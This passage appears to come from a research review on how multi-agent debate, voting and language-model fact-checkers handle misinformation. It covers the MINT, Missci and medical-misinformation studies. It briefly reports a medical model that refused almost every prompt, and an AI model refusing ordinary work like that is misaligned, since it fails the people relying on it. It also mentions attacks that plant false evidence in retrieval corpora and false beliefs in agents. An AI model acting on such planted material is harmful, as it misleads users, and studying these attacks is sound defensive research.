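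The simple debate had the same number of rounds but far fewer agents, and Han and colleagues did not control for the difference in computation. They also did not test the panel of judges on the news items without a debate, so the panel alone might explain much of the gain.

*Debating Truth* (2025) gives another reason to look closely at the judge. Before training, its moderator often declared the evidence insufficient or conflicting when it was good enough to settle the claim. Its rate of wrong "not enough evidence" verdicts was 25%, and fell to 0.4% after training.

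In the system described in *The Truth Becomes Clearer Through Debate!* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judge is a neural network trained on thousands of news items already labelled real or fake. Two teams of agents running on GPT-4o-mini argue over a news item, and another agent summarises the debate. The network then gives a verdict based on the news item and the debate record.

Liu and colleagues used 1,258 English and 1,951 Chinese test items. They measured performance with F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and wrongly flagged ones, averaged over real and fake news. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 69.1 on the English items and 72.5 on the Chinese, while the full system scored 80.3 and 79.5. This comparison favours the full system because GPT-4o-mini had no training on labelled examples. The full system beat its strongest competitor, ARG, by little more than one point. ARG, which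 also combined a language model with a trained network, scored 79.0 and 78.4.

Removing the debate reduced the system's scores to 78.0 and 76.7, slightly below ARG's, so debate seemed to help somewhat. Removing the trained network lowered them more, to 72.9 and 73.7. Liu and colleagues took most of the competing results, including ARG's, from an earlier paper and did not match the amount of computation the systems used.

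### Checking long texts claim by claim

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not much use. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a "clerk" agent to split the text into separate claims. A "jury" of three agents, with roles such as critic and news author, then discusses each claim for two rounds. The jurors speak in turn, can read what the others have said, and can search the web. A judge takes the majority verdict.

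One claim was that the Pilgrims first landed in Plymouth, Massachusetts, in 1620. The first juror called it true. The other two objected that the Pilgrims had first landed at what is now Provincetown, and the first juror changed its verdict in the second round.

Ning and colleagues compared MAD-Fact with two single-model fact-checkers, SAFE and FIRE, on 1,315 claims from five datasets. They calculated separate F1 scores for true and false claims, which gives ten comparisons. With GPT-4o-mini, they credit MAD-Fact with the best score in eight, but two of these are ties. It lost the other two, both on the largest dataset, which holds almost half the claims. With the stronger GPT-4o and the same debate rules, MAD-Fact led in six and trailed in four.

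On two datasets they also removed the second round, so that each juror spoke only once before the vote. The F1 score for false claims fell from 0.73 to 0.64 on one and from 0.67 to 0.61 on the other. Removing web search lowered the scores more, to 0.57 and 0.48. Removing the second round was the closest any of the three misinformation studies came to comparing debate with plain voting, the main subject of the next section. The test was imperfect, because later jurors could still read earlier statements and the shorter version used less computation. The comparisons with SAFE and FIRE did not equalise computation either, and FIRE was designed to use little of it.

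One version of MAD-Fact saved computation by stopping when all the jurors agreed in the first round. Ning and colleagues found that it performed less well, mainly because the jurors sometimes agreed on a wrong verdict and then had no chance to correct it. Other designs also do extra work only when there is disagreement. The system in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) starts a debate only if the retrieved articles conflict, and the one in *MRAFnd* (2026) uses an arbiter only if its two analysts reach different verdicts. These designs use less computation, but they cannot catch an error that the articles or analysts agree on at the start.

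### When disagreement helps

If debate depends on agents making different mistakes, designers should want agents that disagree. *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on short programming tasks. Each team had a project manager, three coders and an executor that ran the code. When all the agents used the same small Llama model, the team's success rate was 30.7%. Replacing two of the coders with a Qwen and an InternLM model raised it to 46.8%. Adding more Llama coders lowered the success rate.

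Ju and colleagues attribute the improvement to the exchange of different knowledge, but Qwen was also much better at programming than the other two models. An all-Qwen team succeeded 71.5% of the time, slightly more often than the mixed team. The Llama team may have improved mostly because it gained a strong coder. Still, the mixed team beat the average of the three single-model teams, about 36%, so the weakest coder lowered its success rate less than one might expect.

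In a second experiment, the researchers gave one coder a false belief about the programming language, for example that the function for removing duplicates from a list is "distinct()" instead of "set()". With one misinformed coder, the Llama team's success rate stayed between 28.9% and 31.2%, depending on how the belief was planted. The teams were slightly more likely to write code that avoided the disputed function. With ten false beliefs planted by one method, however, the Llama team produced a program in only 62% of attempts, down from 99%.

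Programming is a favourable case, as Ju and colleagues partly acknowledge. A program can often reach the same result in several ways, whereas a factual question usually has one answer. Code that calls a nonexistent function also produces an error message when run, unlike a false sentence about the Earth's crust.

The evidence on whether diverse agents improve fact-checking is mixed. In *Enhancing Fake News Detection with Large Language Models* (2025), debates between agents with different personas identified fake news better than a single model or the other debates tested. In MAD-Fact, however, giving the jurors different roles made little difference, and a jury drawn from three model families did slightly worse than three copies of GPT-4o-mini. Ning and colleagues examined the mixed jury's mistakes and found that its members misled each other more often. Different models may make more independent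 errors, but this does not help when a juror who is wrong persuades the others.

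## The view that the arrangement of the system matters more than any agent's logic

On this view, the outcome depends mainly on which agents receive a false document, who reads whose messages, who speaks last, and how the system turns several answers into one. For example, the members of Ning and colleagues' mixed jury could mislead one another only because the system let them read each other's verdicts.

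### What voting does to a mistake

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote. A well-informed agent is right with probability 0.8, and a misinformed agent with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is as follows.

| Misinformed agents | How the majority can be right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three right (0.8³ = 0.512), or exactly two (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384) | 0.896 |
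| One | Both well-informed agents right (0.8² = 0.64), or one of them and the misinformed agent (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.096) | 0.736 |
| Two | The well-informed agent and at least one other right (0.8 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.408), or only the two misinformed agents (0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018) | 0.426 |
| Three | All three right (0.3³ = 0.027), or exactly two (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189) | 0.216 |

One false document lowers its reader's chance of being right by 0.5, but it lowers the group's chance by only 0.16. The other two votes dilute the misinformed agent's mistake, even though no other agent has read or corrected its answer. Voting has the opposite effect when most agents are misinformed. Three misinformed agents voting together have a 0.216 chance of being right, compared with 0.3 for one alone.

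Copies of one model often share errors, which changes the result. In the extreme case, the well-informed agents all agree with each other, as do the misinformed agents, and the vote returns the larger group's answer. That answer is right with probability 0.8 if at most one agent is misinformed, and 0.3 if two or three are. Shared errors therefore cancel the benefit of polling several well-informed agents. They protect against a lone misinformed agent, because the other two never split, but accuracy falls to 0.3 once a second agent reads the false document.

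### Whether debate adds anything to the vote

A debate that ends in a vote benefits from counting several answers and may also benefit from the arguments. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated these effects by comparing a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote held after two, three or five rounds of debate. The agents were five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters or Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and they answered seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. In some debates every agent read all the others' answers, in some each agent read only a few of them, and in some a central agent collected the answers and wrote a new one.

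The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the seven sets.

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Best form of debate | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Debate, all read all, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate with a central agent, five rounds | 66.7 | 56.7 |

On average, voting alone did better than every form of debate. Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently beat a single agent, but in most cases their averages for the central-agent debates are lower than those for a single agent.

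With Qwen, the vote's lead came from the two sets of maths questions. On arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% for the form of debate that did best overall. On the other five sets, that form of debate was slightly ahead, by 70.3% to 69.1%. With Llama, the vote was ahead on those five sets as well. Three copies of GPT-4 gave almost the same results with and without debate on four sets of questions. Agents with different professional roles did slightly better on medical questions when they debated. The evidence that debate adds little to a vote is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

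This seems to contradict Du and colleagues, who found that debate beat voting on school maths. Choi and colleagues suggest that the program that extracts the agents' answers may explain part of the difference. When they used Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told each agent to state its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. The program had been marking some correct answers wrong because it could not find them in the text.

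### Why debate might leave accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, in which an agent's belief works like an urn of marked balls. Suppose the urn holds ten balls, eight marked with the right answer and two with a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right with probability 0.8. It then reads the answers of all three agents, including its own, and adds a ball marked with each one.

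If all three agents start with the same urn, they will give 2.4 right answers on average. The expected share of right balls after the round is (8 + 2.4) ÷ (10 + 3), which is again 0.8. In general, if an urn holds *S* balls, a share *p* of them right, and the agent reads *n* answers that are each right with probability *p*, then:

**expected new share = (pS + pn) ÷ (S + n) = p**

A quantity is a *martingale* if its expected next value always equals its present value. On a single question, the share can still rise to 11/13 after three right answers or fall to 8/13 after three wrong ones. Over many questions, the gains and losses cancel out, so debate alone does not raise an agent's expected correctness.

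The proof requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief among the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but it may fail when agents start with different beliefs or read only their neighbours in a line or ring.

The model also assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. A right answer with a good proof and a wrong answer with a bad proof each add one ball to the urn. Supporters of debate expect good arguments to persuade more often than bad ones, but the model rules this out. The theorem therefore cannot settle whether argument helps, and only experiments can show whether real agents behave as the model assumes.

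Choi and colleagues' measurements roughly fit the model. Between the first and fifth rounds, the Qwen agents' average accuracy changed by less than five percentage points on six of the seven sets, but on formal logic it fell from 49% to 40%. These figures leave out any change between the agents' private answers and the first round of debate. That first exchange may have lowered accuracy considerably. On arithmetic, a Qwen agent working alone was right 81% of the time, while the debating agents averaged 54% in the first round.

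In another test, the researchers locked an agent's answer for the rest of the debate once it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average was about 83%, compared with 71% in an ordinary debate. Part of this gain is automatic, because an agent that changes its answer at random will eventually hit the right one and then keep it. The method also requires knowing the right answers in advance. In a more practical version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the average to 75%, below the 77% for a vote with no debate.

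The urn can also illustrate what might happen when only some agents are misinformed. In this version, each misinformed agent starts with three right balls out of ten, and all the agents read one another's answers for one round before they vote. Reading lowers the vote's accuracy from 0.736 to 0.714 with one misinformed agent, raises it from 0.426 to 0.439 with two, and hardly changes it with three. It pulls the agents towards the group's average, which lowers accuracy when most of them are well informed and raises it when most are misinformed.

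### Giving some of the agents a false passage

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tests real models in this situation. The agents are "benign" in that they all follow the same procedure and none tries to deceive the others, but some have read something false.

The MINT dataset has 1,142 questions of three kinds. Some require common sense to fill in a blank, some ask whether most people would consider an action ethical, and some are factual, such as which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855 (Cambodia). For each question, Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote a false statement meant to suggest a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda, producing 10,278 passages in total.

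The researchers tested three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download: Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. They first gave passages to single agents. A false passage about the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Irrelevant passages and empty filler usually lowered it by no more than 6 points, and true passages about the question raised it. The style of the false passages made little difference, so the drop in accuracy came mainly from their content.

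In the main debates, three copies of one model spoke in a fixed order. Each agent could read the current draft answer and recent messages, then either agreed with the draft or proposed an improvement. Becker and colleagues gave the same false passage to none, one, two or all three agents and chose at random which ones received it.

The researchers ended the debates in two ways. In one, the agents voted anonymously on their final answers after three turns, and continued for up to two more turns if the vote tied. In the other, which the researchers call consensus, the system took the answer of whichever agent spoke last.

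Becker and colleagues tested what discussion contributed by comparing each debate with an exposure-matched baseline, a vote among three copies of the same model that did not communicate. Comparing the debate with a single misinformed agent would have been unfair, because a group with two well-informed members has an advantage even before the discussion starts.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate debate was than this baseline when the debate ended in a vote. A negative number means the agents did better without debating.

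| Task | Model | One misinformed | Two misinformed | Three misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Llama 3.3 | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| Factual | GLM-4.7 | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| Factual | GPT-OSS | 0 | +13 | +11 |
| Ethics | Llama 3.3 | −7 | +21 | +11 |
| Ethics | GLM-4.7 | −7 | +21 | +24 |
| Ethics | GPT-OSS | −12 | +14 | +13 |
| Common sense | Llama 3.3 | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| Common sense | GLM-4.7 | −2 | +14 | +5 |
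| Common sense | GPT-OSS | −6 | +12 | +10 |

With one misinformed agent, debate was never clearly better than the baseline, and it was worse on the ethics questions for all three models. Each figure is based on only 98 to 183 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. With no misinformed agents, debate and voting were about equally accurate, as Choi and colleagues had found in most of their tests.

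### Why debate looked robust

GPT-OSS's results on the ethics questions show how debate can appear to resist misinformation when it does not. A single agent answered 86% of the questions correctly without the false passage and 32% with it. In debates, accuracy fell from 89% with no misinformed agents to 73% with one. This smaller drop makes it look as if the well-informed agents corrected the misinformed one.

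When three agents voted without speaking to each other, accuracy fell only from 87% to 85%, because the two well-informed agents outvoted the misinformed one. The apparent robustness of debate therefore came from outnumbering the misinformed agent. Discussion made the result worse by giving that agent a chance to persuade the others.

These figures also suggest that the agents largely shared their errors. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right 95%, 82%, 48% and 24% of the time with zero, one, two and three misinformed agents. The actual rates were 87%, 85%, 39% and 30%. This is much closer to the pattern for fully shared errors, in which accuracy falls sharply once a second agent is misinformed. Adding voters did not help either. When 15 copies of GPT-OSS all read the false passage, their vote was right 32% of the time, the same rate as a single copy.

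### Where talking helped

Debate usually beat the baseline when two or three agents were misinformed. The largest gain was 24 points when the debate ended in a vote and 29 points under the last-speaker rule. When all three GLM agents had read a false passage about a factual question, their separate votes were right 9% of the time. Debate raised this to 27% with a final vote and 36% with the last-speaker rule.

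The urn model predicts almost no gain when all the agents are equally misinformed, so gains this large suggest that the agents were doing more than counting answers. Some agents may have given the right answer despite the false passage, and others may have recognised that answer as right when they read it, which is how debate is supposed to work.

Becker and colleagues also found that true information spread more easily than false information on the common-sense questions. When only one agent read a true passage, the group gained 48% to 81% as much as when all three read it. A false passage given to one agent caused only 25% to 28% of the loss that occurred when all three read it. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and there was none for GLM.

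Some of the gains may come from the placement of the false passage rather than from discussion. In the debates, the passage was part of the description of an agent's role, but in the baseline it came after the question, introduced as information the agent had. A model may trust the same passage more in one position than in the other, and the comparison does not separate this effect from the effect of discussion.

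Discussion never fully repaired the damage. A debate among three misinformed agents was still 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not read the false passage. Llama's debates on common-sense questions were also less accurate than its separate votes at every level of exposure.

### Who speaks last and who decides

The adoption rates help explain how a wrong answer spreads. After the first turn, well-informed agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer in 10% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and task. When they disagreed with a well-informed peer, they adopted its answer more often, in 26% to 71% of cases, partly because such a peer was usually right.

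The misinformed agent disagreed with its peers much more often, which gave it more chances to change their answers, but it was not unusually persuasive. Later experiments try to separate the effect of its reasons from the pressure of disagreement.

The other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke later. They did so in 0% to 17% of cases when it spoke first, 8% to 33% when it spoke second, and 24% to 62% when it spoke last. When it spoke last, the next agent to speak had just read the false material, which was no more convincing in that position.

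This effect is large enough to distort an experiment. In a separate set of debates, the misinformed agent always spoke last. On factual questions, Llama agents appeared to adopt its answer 60 percentage points more often than a well-informed peer's. When the researchers randomized the speaking order, the difference disappeared.

Speaking last matters even more when the last speaker decides the group's answer. With one misinformed agent, voting was 7 to 13 points more accurate than the last-speaker rule on the ethics questions, mainly because the misinformed agent sometimes decided the answer. With three misinformed agents, the last-speaker rule ranged from about as accurate as voting to 9 points more accurate. Becker and colleagues suggest that the last speaker can combine the answers better than a vote can because it has read the whole exchange.

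They advise designers to choose voting if they expect a minority of agents to be misinformed and the last-speaker rule if they expect a majority. Designers will rarely know which to expect. If several agents send similar queries to the same search engine, a page with false information may well reach all of them or none.

Systems can also give more weight to more confident agents. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that this worked slightly better than a plain majority vote, provided they first adjusted the agents' confidence scores to match how often the agents were right. Weighting by confidence may not help against misinformation, because an agent that does not know its material is false has no reason to be less confident.

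In the MINT experiments, debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, while the separate votes used 900 to 4,800. When one agent was misinformed, the extra computation did not improve the results.

### How far the results extend

Becker and colleagues chose passages that were likely to mislead. For the debates, they kept only questions where two judging models agreed that the plain false statement supported a wrong answer. On the ethics and common-sense questions, these statements did three to seven times more damage to a single agent than the rejected ones, so an ordinary false web page might do much less harm. The two judges, GLM and GPT-OSS, were also among the three models tested. GLM remained the easiest to mislead and Llama the hardest when the researchers left out the judgements of the model under test.

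The groups were small, with three agents in most debates and five in some on common-sense questions. Each group used copies of one model, and all its misinformed agents read the same passage. Groups that mix models or draw on different sources might share fewer errors. The study also left out closed frontier models, such as the strongest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may be harder to mislead. Becker and colleagues also tested two remedies, a warning sentence and a verifier, which are discussed later with the other safeguards.

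### What still depends on the agent

Both studies show that the arrangement matters, but they cannot show that it matters more than the agents' logic, because neither compared agents that reason well with agents that reason badly. Choi and colleagues planted no errors, and MINT's passages are false statements, often with no supporting argument.

Accuracy also differed widely between models in the same arrangement. When all three agents had read a false passage about a common-sense question and voted without discussion, Llama was right 59% of the time and GPT-OSS 38%. This gap is larger than any gain from debate on those questions.

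An agent's own resistance to misinformation affects the majority vote more when all three agents are misinformed than when only one is. Suppose better training raised a misinformed agent's chance of being right from 0.3 to 0.6. With one misinformed agent, the majority's accuracy would rise only from 0.736 to 0.832, because the other two already outvote it most of the time. With three, it would rise from 0.216 to 0.648, a bigger improvement than debate or a different decision rule achieved anywhere in MINT. Keeping the false document away from two of the three agents would instead raise accuracy from 0.216 to 0.736 with no extra training, but only if the designer can give those two agents a different source.

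## The view that false evidence misleads fact-checkers more than bad logic

The misinformed agents in MINT read a false passage, had no reason to doubt it, and mostly reasoned logically from it to their answers. On this view, automated fact-checkers usually fail in the same way, because they trust a false premise or an authoritative source. If so, a checker that reasoned perfectly would still reach wrong verdicts, and teaching it to spot fallacies would help little.

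### How valid reasoning reaches a wrong verdict

An assistant might summarise discharge notes, which hospitals write when a patient goes home. Suppose one note wrongly advises a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The assistant might reason that the hospital's notes give correct advice, that this note recommends cold milk, and that cold milk is therefore correct advice. This reasoning is valid, but its first premise is false, and finding that error takes medical knowledge or a second source.

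Trusting the note is usually a good policy. If 99 in 100 recommendations in such notes are correct, an assistant that accepts all of them is right 99% of the time, while one that flags all of them raises 99 false alarms for every error it catches. But if a researcher plants an error in every note, the assistant that accepts them all fails every time. Such tests measure how a model behaves when its source is wrong, but the harm in practice also depends on how often sources are wrong.

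### The *Lancet Digital Health* study

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, giving 20 language models more than 3.4 million prompts, all containing false medical information. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, mentions only nine models and a million prompts, but the *Lancet* commentary in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* gives the larger figures.

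The false statements came in three kinds of text. The first was real discharge notes. The researchers added one false recommendation to each, including the one about cold milk. The second was common health myths from Reddit, and the third was 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked.

The study gave each model every item once with a neutral prompt and ten times with prompts that were each built around a different fallacy. The model had to judge whether the text contained false information and, separately, whether it contained a fallacy. The table combines figures and wording from two accounts of the study, Henry Miller's for Science-Based Medicine and Dennstädt's in *Medical False Statements*.

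| Framing | What the prompt added | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 32% |
| Appeal to authority | A senior clinician endorses the statement | 35% |
| Slippery slope | Ignoring the statement could have serious medical consequences | 34% |
| Appeal to popularity | Many people support the statement | about 12% |

Most of the other framings also lowered acceptance or made little difference. Appeals to authority raised it slightly, whereas in LoFa they changed GPT-4's answer on about a third of the questions.

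The kind of text seemed to matter far more than the framing. With neutral prompts, the models accepted 46.1% of the false recommendations in discharge notes but only 8.9% of the Reddit myths. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of clinical style, because the discharge notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims. Someone has probably debunked a popular Reddit myth online, so a model may have learned that it is false. The researchers made up the recommendations in the discharge notes, and some of them, like the cold milk, sound harmless. To isolate the effect of style, they would have had to put the same false claims into both kinds of text.

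Acceptance also varied widely between models. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while Gemma-3-4b-it, a much smaller model from Google, accepted more than 60%. Larger models generally did better, but models with extra medical training did worse than general-purpose ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the false statements, but only because it refused almost every prompt.

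The neutral prompt told the models to look for incorrect information. An assistant asked only to summarise a note gets no such instruction, so it might let more errors through. However, the models named in these accounts date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

### Why an open fallacy can act as a warning

It seems odd that a bad argument for a claim would make a model less likely to believe it. Science-Based Medicine suggests that models have learned to associate phrases such as "everyone knows" with faulty reasoning. This is plausible, since advertisements for quack remedies use such phrases and debunking articles quote them.

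A weak reason can also be evidence that the writer has no better one. A doctor who could cite a clinical trial would be unlikely to mention that many people support the treatment. This does not apply to the two framings that raised acceptance, because experienced clinicians do endorse good advice, and ignoring good advice can have serious consequences. In medicine, these two framings look more like evidence than the others do, so the models' response to them fits the view that false evidence is a bigger danger than bad logic.

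The appeal to popularity may have made the models more suspicious of every statement, rather than better at judging them. Because all the statements were false, either change would have looked like an improvement. To tell which had happened, the researchers would have needed to add the same framings to correct medical advice, which the models might have rejected just as often.

The wording of the question may have contributed too. In the examples Miller quotes, the neutral prompt asks whether a recommendation contains anything medically incorrect, while the appeal-to-authority prompt asks whether the statement is medically correct. A model that tends to answer "yes" would reject the statement in the first case and accept it in the second. If the other prompts differed in similar ways, part of the measured effect may come from the wording rather than the fallacy.

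### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

Models that trust authoritative text may also judge an argument's logic by its source. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested this on people and models. They took reader comments on news stories, half of them containing a fallacy, and varied only how the comments' authors were labeled.

Each of the 505 participants rated the logic of 32 comments on a five-point scale. One group read that a human had written the comments, and another that an AI had. A third read that a human had written them with AI help, a fourth that an AI had written them with human help, and a fifth saw no label. In fact, humans had written all the comments with AI assistance.

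Participants rated the comments without fallacies at about 3.8 points, whatever the label. They rated the fallacious comments at 2.4 with no label and 2.5 when they thought an AI had written them, but at about 3.4 when the label named a human as the main or only author. The human label therefore reduced the gap in ratings between the two kinds of comment from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. Participants who saw that label also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less carefully.

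Nahar and colleagues then gave the comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No two labels produced reliably different ratings. But people who saw no label separated comments with fallacies from those without them more sharply than any of the models did. Gemini rated comments without fallacies 1.2 points higher than those with fallacies, and the difference was about 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and Claude.

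These results are compatible with the medical study because a label such as "written by a human" does not imply expertise, and the models had to judge logic rather than truth. Who wrote an argument can be a good guide to whether its premises are true, but it does not affect whether the conclusion follows from them. A model could therefore be right to ignore the source when checking an inference, and still trust a false discharge note because it appears to come from a hospital.

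### Planted evidence

Trust in sources is a bigger problem when an attacker can choose what the checker reads. In their survey, Wei and colleagues describe attacks that add false documents to the collections a fact-checking system searches, so that the system retrieves them as evidence. They warn that an agent that browses the web or works with other agents may then carry the error through several steps. Research on the Fact2Fiction attack also indicates that planted evidence can mislead fact-checking agents.

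A planted document can mislead a fact-checker without containing a fallacy. If it reports an invented trial with a clear result, the verdict can follow validly from it. Debate between agents would not necessarily expose the forgery, since both sides might rely on the same document.

### The reply: true evidence, wrongly used

However, much misinformation cites a real study that does not justify the claim. The source exists, the quotation is accurate and the finding may be sound, so only checking the inference from the study to the claim can catch the error.

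*Missci* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) collected cases of this kind from Health Feedback, an organisation that works with scientists to review medical claims. Of its 527 articles on inaccurate claims, 150 (28%) linked to at least one scientific publication that the claim misrepresented. This figure comes from one organisation, and most of the cases the researchers used concerned COVID-19. They reconstructed 184 arguments, which contained 435 gaps between what a study found and what someone claimed based on it.

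One of the claims is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. It rests on a 2005 laboratory study in which researchers infected cells with a coronavirus and then added chloroquine. Low concentrations halved the infection, and higher ones reduced it by more than 90%. These results are genuine, but the claim requires three further inferences.

| What the study tested | What the claim is about | Missing step | Fallacy |
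|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in a laboratory | Patients | What works in cells works in people, because the body consists of cells | Composition: assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole |
| The virus that causes SARS | The virus that causes COVID-19 | The two viruses behave alike | False equivalence |
| Chloroquine | Hydroxychloroquine | The two drugs have the same effect | False equivalence |

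A checker that confirmed only the citation and the percentages would find nothing wrong. It also has to identify what the study did not test, which the claim does not indicate. But it should not conclude that hydroxychloroquine fails against COVID-19, because the three gaps mean only that this study cannot show that the drug works. On this evidence alone, the right verdict is "not enough information".

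Glockner and colleagues describe such arguments formally. Let *p₀* be the accurate finding, *p₁* to *pₙ* the missing steps, and *c* the false claim. Then:

**p₀ alone does not support c, but p₀, p₁, …, pₙ together do**

They accept strong support without strict proof, because medical evidence rarely proves anything with certainty. A checker refutes the argument by finding the missing steps and showing that at least one is unjustified.

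The formula also makes the two views harder to separate. Once someone writes down an argument's missing step, its conclusion follows from its premises, and the mistake becomes a false premise. Bad logic and false premises can therefore be two descriptions of the same error. The difference still matters in practice, because a fact-checker can look up a stated premise but has to work out an unstated one before checking it.

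Glockner and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could do this. For each gap, they gave it the claim, the accurate finding and the study detail that exposed the problem, such as the use of cell cultures. They asked it to write the missing step and name its fallacy. GPT-4 named an accepted fallacy for at least one gap in 57% of the arguments, compared with 26% for random choice.

GPT-4 was better at finding the bad step than at naming the fallacy in it. The researchers checked a sample of its answers by hand and judged that, with its better prompt, 87% of the steps it wrote would bridge the gap, but only about half came with the right fallacy. People also find fallacies hard to name. For example, one claim applied a finding about the virus's spike protein to vaccines. An annotator could call this ambiguity, because it treats two proteins as one, or false equivalence, because it assumes that they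 behave alike. For a fact-checker, finding the gap between virus and vaccine matters more than choosing between these names.

### What happens when a checker reads the misused study

In a second paper, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024), Glockner, Hou and colleagues linked the arguments to passages from the original studies. They then asked four language models whether 84 of the false claims were true, first without evidence and then with the relevant passages. For comparison, they did the same with 100 true health claims from other datasets. The table gives the percentage of claims each model called true.

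| Model | False claims, no evidence | False claims, with passages | True claims, no evidence | True claims, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0 | 23.8 | 29.7 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3 | 8.3 | 44.4 | 68.7 | 80.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 38.9 | 47.3 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4 | 3.6 | 27.4 | 49.7 | 55.0 |

Genuine research made all four models much more likely to accept the false claims, even though the passages included the details that undermined those claims. GPT-4 accepted 24 percentage points more of the false claims but only 5 points more of the true ones, so the evidence made it worse at telling them apart. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 also became worse, while Llama 2 improved slightly. These comparisons are rough because the true claims came from different datasets.

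The models may have recognised many of the claims from fact-checking articles in their training data. That would explain why they accepted so few when given no evidence, but it would also make the later failures more troubling, because a model that already had reason to reject a claim accepted it after reading a study that did not support it.

Specialised fact-checking models had the same difficulty. Glockner and colleagues trained four versions of a model on existing collections of scientific claims. The models gave the right verdict on those collections 82% to 91% of the time, but on the misrepresented studies they called 37% to 56% of the false claims true. When a passage contained both the finding behind a claim and a detail that undermined the claim, the detail hardly affected the verdict. The models seemed to respond to the apparent match between the claim and the passage without checking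 whether the passage supported the claim.

This is good evidence against the strongest form of the view, since no false evidence entered the system. It does not show that bad inference does more damage than false evidence. The false passages in MINT harmed single agents about as much, but the questions and models were different. To rank the two dangers, researchers would have to give the same models the same false claims, sometimes with a forged study that would support the claim if it were real, and sometimes with a genuine study that does not support it.

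### Fallacies as a sign of misinformation

If misinformation often relies on bad reasoning, a system might be able to detect it by looking for fallacies. Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues (2025) point out in *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus* that this would be especially useful early in an epidemic or a war, before anyone knows the facts. A fact-checker then has little evidence to retrieve, but it can still examine the reasoning in a text.

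According to *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (2023), Musi and colleagues found fallacies in 621 (55%) of 1,135 news items and social media posts about COVID-19 that fact-checkers had examined. This figure alone doesn't show how useful fallacies are as a warning sign that a claim is false. That depends on how much more often they occur in arguments for false claims than in arguments for true ones.

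Let *f* be the share of claims that are false, *x* the share of false claims that people defend with a fallacy, and *y* the share of true claims that they defend with one. If a system finds every fallacy and flags nothing else, then:

**share of flagged claims that are false = fx ÷ (fx + (1 − f)y)**

Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are false, and people use fallacies to defend 60% of the false claims and 30% of the true ones. A system that flags every claim defended with a fallacy would flag 180 false claims and 210 true ones. Only 46% of the flagged claims would be false, compared with 30% of all claims. A fact-checker that rejected every flagged claim would reject 210 true claims and miss 120 false ones.

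These numbers are invented, but *y* is unlikely to be close to zero, because people often argue badly for true claims. Someone may believe that smoking causes cancer because a famous actor said so, or that vaccines are safe because a neighbour had no side effects. A fallacy label shows that one argument gives little support to its conclusion, but other arguments may support it very well.

Real detectors also make many mistakes. In preliminary tests, Glockner and colleagues found that language models reported fallacies in 85% to 99% of the false claims about misrepresented studies, but also in 78% to 99% of the true claims. With the lowest rate from each range, and equal numbers of true and false claims, 52% of the flagged claims would be false, compared with 50% if claims were flagged at random. The models flagged so many true claims partly because they were asked which fallacy applied, not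 whether there was one.

The medical study found a similar problem. According to Science-Based Medicine, every model recognised more than 80% of the fallacies researchers had added to the prompts. But the models also reported fallacies in up to 62% of the neutral prompts, which had no fallacy added.

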